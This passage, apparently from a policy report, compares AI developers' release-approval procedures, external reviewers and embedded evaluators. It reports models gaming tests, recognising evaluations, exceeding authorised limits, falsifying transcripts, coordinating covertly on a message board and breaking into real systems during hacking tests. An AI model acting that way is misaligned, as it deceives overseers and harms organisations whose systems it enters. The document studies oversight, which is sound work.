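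The policy also doesn't specify who appoints or removes the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is a member of staff, so management, led by the chief executive, presumably has that power. The English rules on psychiatric detention forbid an assessor from signing with someone whose work they direct, so Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would probably fail that test.

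They would probably fail the financial test too. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who presumably owns a good deal of the company. A co-founder can refuse more easily than an ordinary employee because he is harder to dismiss, but he also has more to lose if a refusal hurts the business. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. An officer who held $50 million of them would lose $500,000 if delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%.

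Investors don't always punish caution, though. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays and the shares were up about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a refusal that lost the company a major product.

Both officers start from the same Risk Report, so an error in it could mislead both. The Responsible Scaling Officer can question the engineers who ran the tests, but the policy doesn't require it. Other provisions partly make up for this. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and one of them may know a fact that the drafters left out. However, employees who see only the final version might not object until after the officers have decided. Staff can also report breaches of the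 policy anonymously, and at least one director receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and new models can come out between reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish one, and staff may already be using the model by then. The policy calls for internal criticism and a joint determination only for Risk Reports. For a launch between reports, its clearest safeguard is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve "relevant" decisions.

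### When the board and the Trust must approve

The officers normally tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they have decided, but don't need permission from either. The Trust is a group of outsiders without shares in Anthropic who can choose some of its directors.

Both bodies must approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. If three companies each have a model that could help an amateur make a weapon, a fourth can correctly say that releasing another changes little. But if every company reasons this way, none of them ever has to make its model safe, so it is sensible to require more approvals for this argument than for others.

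The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument about competitors played a major role. The two officers who approve the report would lose their sole authority if it did, and they could avoid the extra approvals by judging that the model's own risk is low. The board and the Trust would see the report and the internal criticism, and could object, only after the officers had made the decision.

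Anthropic's policy used to leave less to judgement. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 version replaced this with promises that depend partly on competitors. For example, Anthropic will delay a very capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

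That could well be true, but it makes refusing harder. Without a fixed rule to point to, an officer has to persuade a chief executive to accept a commercial loss that competitors may not share, rather than just show that the protections are missing.

The officers can propose changes to the policy, but only the board can approve them, after consulting the Trust. The policy was revised four times between April and July 2026. According to Anthropic, the 29 April revision gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

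### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

An external reviewer is a person or organisation outside the developer that assesses its models or risk reports. Anthropic must obtain a review if two conditions are both met:

- The Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. Roughly, the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or automation is plausibly the main reason that AI is progressing at least twice as fast as it otherwise would.
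- The public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that this is so, and one of them is enough.

The Trust can also demand a review when neither condition applies.

The timetable makes this review more like an audit than a second signature. After the two officers approve a Risk Report, it goes to the board and the Trust. Within a week of that, Anthropic sends it to the reviewer and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments may arrive 37 days after the directors receive the report, and even longer after the officers' decision. The reviewer can criticise the decision but can't stop it. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment and hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust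 consider the report.

The policy is much stricter about the reviewer's ties than about those of the two officers. It bars the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and anyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also cannot have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or live with them. The English detention rules don't cover a reviewer's superiors, but including them is a good idea because a manager with shares in Anthropic could put pressure on a reviewer who has none.

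Anthropic's policy still has gaps. It allows a reviewer who left the company last month, provided she has sold her shares, whereas the American audit rules make a former lead auditor sit out two audits. It doesn't count close friendships as conflicts of interest. It also says reviewers should not be teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, so a team that earns 90% of its income from them could arguably qualify.

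Anthropic selects the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval. This is better than the old arrangement in Gujarat, where a factory could hire any auditor it liked. But the Trust can only accept or reject the names Anthropic proposes, and there are few candidates because few organisations can do this work. Reuters reports in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that experts have raised concerns about the independence of reviewers whom developers choose.

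#### A threshold that Anthropic judges for itself

An outside reviewer would be especially useful for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, but review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic has concluded that it has. This became a practical problem in 2026, when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had concluded they had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2.

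On 10 November Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic reported that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether review is now compulsory. The rule applies to reports that cover a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without having such a model.

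Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires, since METR reviewed the August report before the company had concluded that the threshold was met. A voluntary review can be as thorough as a compulsory one, but a company can stop agreeing to voluntary reviews when it expects an unfavourable answer.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most advanced, to improve future models. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is less than half the time Anthropic gives its external reviewers, so a review that started on the first day of the wait could finish more than two weeks after Anthropic had begun using the model to develop its successor. A 60-day wait would leave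 time to finish the review and act on it.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, separates advice from decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, in effect the chief executive or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

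The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

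The Safety Advisory Group can't block a release, and its members work for the chief executive whose decisions they advise on. Their advice can still influence an honest leader, and it creates a record that the board committee can read.

The committee can halt a release under agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval, so a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. To do that, it has to notice a problem, usually from information that management gave it.

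The committee is also only partly independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor, and the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. This makes it more independent than a committee of company executives would be. But the Foundation owned about 26% of the business after the 2025 reorganisation, so it gains financially when the company does well.

Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after the breach. The fullest recent account of its practice is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Including internal use is a clear improvement on a sign-off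 that covers only public launches. OpenAI is less specific about who approves. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but doesn't say how often that happens.

It has also been hard for outsiders to tell who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

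### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, set up a Deployment Safety Board with members from both companies to review models and provide a second sign-off before release. Two episodes raised doubts about whether every model went to the board.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then unreleased, without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some small trials had included results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

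The test seems to have been small, and Microsoft ran it, not OpenAI. But it showed that an approver, however independent, can't refuse a model that nobody submits. OpenAI's directors didn't learn of the skipped review through a formal channel. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway, according to *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the servers had required a code from the safety board before the model went live, Microsoft's staff could not have skipped the review by accident.

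The other episode concerns Altman himself. In May 2026, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had told her a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She said she had checked this with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Hagey had already described the incident and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In her account, Altman said the legal department had decided that no review was necessary, but the company's top lawyer told Murati he had said no such thing.

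If this is accurate, Murati went to the person whose opinion Altman was supposedly reporting. Peter Bennett failed to make the same kind of check when Shipman claimed to have the coroner's agreement. One question was enough to test Altman's claim, but no procedure required Murati to ask it.

The testimony is one person's account, though. The court dismissed Musk's claims because they were filed too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had misled anyone. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and said that Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, was trying to slow it down. OpenAI can also point to the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. According to OpenAI's summary, the investigators concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. That conclusion concerns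 the directors' motives and doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. Altman and the lawyers may also have innocently misunderstood each other.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, or for how it reported its work to them. According to CBS News, Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

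OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is the best evidence that its procedure can lead to a refusal, because a finished model is expensive and holding it back disappoints customers and investors. OpenAI has since cited the decision as an example of slowing down until a model meets its safety standards.

However, the public statement didn't reveal who refused. The safety staff may have overruled colleagues who wanted to launch, the board committee may have intervened, or Altman may have decided by himself. Either of the first two would show that somebody at OpenAI can stop a release the chief executive wants, while the third would show only that he was cautious on this occasion.

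This refusal was also easier than some others would be. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because of the Hugging Face breach, and days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two government agencies. Paying customers would also have noticed the fault, since few people want software that exceeds its instructions and then reports poorly on what it did. The commercial and safety reasons for refusing therefore partly overlapped. The decision would be harder for a model that satisfied every customer but might help a few of them make a weapon.

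### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its internal approvers a clearer veto than OpenAI gives its advisers. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" can't go on general release until a corporate governance body has found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The same edition extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

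An earlier edition of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might approve releases. Their members are mostly senior Google staff, so they have the same employer and probably own shares in it. They also judge a safety case that the developer's own teams wrote. The framework doesn't bar council members from approving a model from their own department, or require them to question people who didn't work on the safety case. Google DeepMind may consult outside experts, but approval doesn't depend on them.

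Meta leaves more to its executives. Under its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, research and product teams assess a model, and a group of senior leaders then approves it, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta promised not to release a model with "high" risk until safeguards had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one with "critical" risk. These promises matter more at Meta than at most developers because it has published the weights of many of its models.

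xAI's August 2025 risk management framework relies mainly on test scores. For example, a model should lie less than half the time on an honesty test and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Unlike a colleague's judgment, a test score can't be changed by persuasion. But the company chooses and runs the tests itself, and a model could pass the honesty test while lying 49% of the time. The framework makes named staff responsible for particular risks but doesn't require a second person to approve a release.

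### How the procedures compare

The scores in the table are based on what each company's published procedure requires, and staff may do more in practice. A "separate examination" means testing or inspecting the model itself. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 frameworks.

| Company and approver | Excludes ties? | Separate examination? | Independent questioning? | Who selects the approver? | Can the approver refuse? |
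|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | No | No | No | Not specified; presumably management | Probably; no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive |
| Anthropic, external reviewer | Yes | No; reviews the Risk Report | No | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | No; publishes comments |
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | No | No | No | OpenAI | No; advises |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Partly; the Foundation owns shares | No | No | The Foundation | Yes, but a release doesn't need its approval |
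| Google DeepMind, internal councils | No | No; reviews the safety case | No | Google | Yes |
| Meta, senior leaders | No | No | No | Meta | Yes |
| xAI, no second approver | No | No | No | Nobody | No; relies on test scores |

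## Examining an AI model independently

None of the second approvers in that table has to test the model. Most of them read assessments by the developer's own staff, so they will probably miss whatever the staff missed or left out. An outsider can run separate tests only if the developer cooperates, because the developer controls the model and keeps most of the records.

### What an examiner needs

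An examiner needs both the version of the model that customers will get, with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the same model without those safeguards. When the guarded version refuses a request, the examiner can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer, which matters if someone later bypasses the filter. Testing only the unguarded version doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

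The examiner also needs the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. It can reveal that the model reached a good answer by cheating or treated the task as a test. But if the developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may only learn to leave that reasoning out of the text, so the examiner has to know how the developer trained the model. Training records can also show whether the training data included the test questions.

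Some tests need a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, that lower-budget tests may understate the danger of cyberattacks. Outsiders often can't match a developer's budget. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on large budgets, internal methods or settings unavailable to the public, and that other developers do much the same.

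Some reviewers have had more than 20 working days to examine a model before its release, others less than a week, and some have had no access until afterwards. Reviewers should choose their own tests, because a developer could otherwise pick ones its model has already passed.

Developers have a fair reason to limit examiners' access, since anyone with deep access could steal the model or tamper with it. The British defence think tank RUSI published a matrix showing the security risks of each type of access (RUSI, 2026). Examiners can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, but they then depend on the developer's computers.

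### What recent reviewers had

Access differed greatly across four reviews published in 2026. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research they were supposed to help with (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

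| Review | Time and access | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, preview of Claude Opus 4.5 | Raw chain of thought, which AISI did not have for GPT-5 | Tested only sabotage of safety research, in a limited set of scenarios |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final version and a "railfree" one, raw chain of thought, written answers from OpenAI | Could not establish whether training was teaching models to evade monitoring |
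| METR, four developers | One-month window; the most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Companies could leave without explanation and redact what they had shared |
| Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI | Six days on site; about 1,300 raw transcripts; talks with nine researchers | Could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly |

Commercial firms also test models before release. Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, checks how well models can hack. Its tests take days or weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

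Extra days can change the result of a review. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they substantially revised their report each time because they had better data.

A reviewer also has to be free to publish. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says its own conclusions didn't change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

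METR had better terms for its report on the four developers, published in May 2026, because none of them had the right to approve the report. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. The public would then have seen no sign of trouble, just as an inspector sees none when a first signer drops a strict approver and the file doesn't record it. METR also says that it needs good working relationships with developers, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR takes no payment for these reviews, which removes a financial tie, but it still depends on developers for access, which they provide free along with computing credits.

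Even a government body can lose access. In 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company left AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1. AISI can still find faults in a model it receives later, but by then the best time to fix them has passed. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that British testing was still voluntary in August 2026, though the minister responsible had not ruled out a law requiring it.

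### Questioning people inside the company

Testing a model won't reveal everything its developers know. An engineer may remember that colleagues repeated a test until the model passed, or that a monitoring system was switched off for a week.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, interviewed key Anthropic employees, and had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report.

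METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The question is worth asking, but the company is the wrong source for the answer because managers may not know about a complaint or may prefer not to mention it. Employees should be able to contact the reviewer directly, with legal protection and without their managers finding out. Form C included a question about whether the doctor had seen each witness alone, and reviewers of AI companies could likewise report whether they saw each interviewee alone. Reviewers should also choose whom to interview, because a company is unlikely to suggest the employees who are most worried.

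Raw records can expose mistakes in a summary. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small, and judged the report's evidence inadequate. But it agreed that the risk was very low, based on two pieces of evidence that didn't depend on the survey. Its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

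Reviewers also have to know whether the records are complete. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were supposed to be isolated from each other but had found a way to exchange messages on a message board. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

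This is a clever check, because anyone who removed an incriminating transcript would also have had to remove its messages. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check still depends on OpenAI. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, so even raw logs need to be checked against other evidence.

The investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have more access, including the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the main model either. Even if that was true, the investigators still couldn't reproduce the model's behaviour. To avoid this, companies would have to preserve the models involved in serious incidents.

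### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will mislead every examiner whose tests it recognises, even if the examiners have never met. Similarly, sending ten inspectors to a restaurant is little better than sending one if the staff know what inspectors look like.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, examiners will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

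$$(1-r)\times 2\%.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the examiners' tests, they will observe a rate of about 0.2%. Pooling the results of five examiners would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. Test recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean record. With no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, an examiner could normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of the runs as tests, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3%.

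Models can often recognize tests when asked to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, while people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

AISI's case study found that models recognise some tests much more easily than others. They did little better than chance at telling records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming tool, from AISI's simulations of ordinary tasks. But when asked, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell AISI's sabotage tests from real use. The simulated setting was evidently realistic, so the sabotage scenario may have given the tests away. This will be hard to fix, because good opportunities for sabotage seldom come up in ordinary work. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not think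 about it unprompted, so these scores don't show how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

Examiners can account for models recognizing tests by building the tests from real tasks, measuring how often models identify them as tests, and publishing that rate with the results. They can also read the raw chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, though a model may suspect one without writing it down. Observing real use avoids this problem, but it happens after the developer's staff have started relying on the model. Evaluators who work inside a developer could observe this use before a public launch. The next section considers whether they should also hold a veto.

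METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the tests it was taking. The model also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by exploiting bugs in the test. METR was trying to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

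METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was so obvious, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might just be better at avoiding detection. An approver who rarely refuses is hard to assess for the same reason, because few refusals could mean either that few proposals were bad or that the approver missed the bad ones.

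### AI models as reviewers

Reviewers increasingly need AI to get through the evidence. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The model produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. They found errors they had missed for some time, and they expect others remain.

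The investigation would have been impossible in the time available without GPT-5.6 Sol's help, but it was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Using an unrelated model on some of the same transcripts might have exposed shared blind spots, as might having people read a random sample instead of extracts the AI had chosen.

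Two AI models can be related. They may start from the same base model, which their developers then train further. A single company may also train two models on much the same data, so that an error in the data reaches both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models made the same mistake. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, most of which had ten choices.

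| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Extra agreement if from the same company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Extra agreement if built on the same architecture | Not measured | 8 points |

Models from the same company agreed more, but most of the agreement remained between models from different companies. A developer that chose a competitor's model as its AI reviewer would therefore remove only a small part of the problem, at least on these questions. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so checking a list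 of declared ties would not have identified the pair as a risk.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, one model marked other models' answers using its own answers as the key. It overrated less accurate models, especially related ones, because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. Such underrating could be dangerous if a developer uses an older model to judge whether a new one is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

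These percentages don't measure how likely a second approver is to err when the first does. An approver who can only approve or refuse has just one way of being wrong, so what matters is how often both approvers are wrong on the same decision. Picking the same wrong answer suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show how much that cause would weaken a sign-off.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models, including the least reliable ones, was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 62. Even if each model had got half the questions wrong, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong on only about one question in 33,000. The joint-failure formula therefore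 applies to a panel of models as it does to a panel of people.

Agreement between models can also mean that the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models appeared to get wrong. On one question, every model chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and on six others, 36 models did, because the test was flawed. A reviewer who sees unrelated models agree against the answer key should check the key by hand.

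Anthropic has used its own models to rate how far its AI research is automated. A Claude model may overrate or underrate another Claude model's contribution, and nobody can tell which from the ratings alone. Anthropic's duty to obtain an external review depends partly on how far the research is automated, so an outsider should rate a random sample of the same work.

### One testing firm behind four incidents

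Examiners can also share a contractor. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into real organisations' computers during tests at the contractor Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on machines with no internet connection, but the machines were online.

The companies disclosed this separately, starting with Anthropic on 30 July. Meta followed on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). OpenAI gave its account that month. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the developers about it in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

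Anthropic says that neither it nor its testing partner knew about the connection. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access, and everyone involved seems to have believed this, much as three people at Citibank shared the same belief about one field. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and it would have been much quicker to check whether the machines could reach the internet.

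Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic describes three incidents with three different fictional scenarios. Both accounts could be right if the three fictional scenarios used the same faulty setup.

Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would have shown what the models can do. The connection to the internet did have a single cause, but models from four developers then broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic itself treated the incidents as evidence about its models. In a September system card, it raised its assessment of catastrophic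 risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the disclosures.

When correcting for a model's ability to recognize tests, an examiner also can't assume that the model always behaves better when it expects one. In the incidents, the models had been told that they were in an exercise whose purpose was to hack something, and thinking that nothing was real may have made them behave worse.

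Sharing a contractor has advantages, since few firms know how to run these tests and Irregular could warn every affected client once it had found the fault. But a contractor also owes its clients confidentiality. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. It says it delayed its full statement until all the customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. That is ordinary business courtesy, but it means that questioning the tester may fail just when the answer matters. Contracts could instead require testing firms to report a shared fault to a regulator immediately.

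If four system cards each report an outside hacking test, a reader might count four separate examinations, even though one firm's mistake could affect them all. Developers should therefore name the firms and test environments behind each result. A second examiner should build its own environment where it can, because faults in a borrowed one would also affect the second examination.

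## Outside approval of AI releases

An examiner can build its own tests and find a serious fault, yet have no power to stop the developer from releasing the model. As of early December 2026, no American law requires anyone outside an AI company to approve a model before release. The power to approve releases could go to an evaluator who works inside the company, an auditor the company hires, a government body or a panel of experts. Developers and governments have tried or planned versions of all four, but mostly to write reports rather than approve releases.

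### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to it immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic moved first. CNA reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories,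 and METR can object publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far.

The arrangement soon produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to describe what was missing, which is much better than removing it without telling readers. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, which is uncomfortable because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

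OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four partners. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't veto a release or publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but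 it will report its full findings directly to OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

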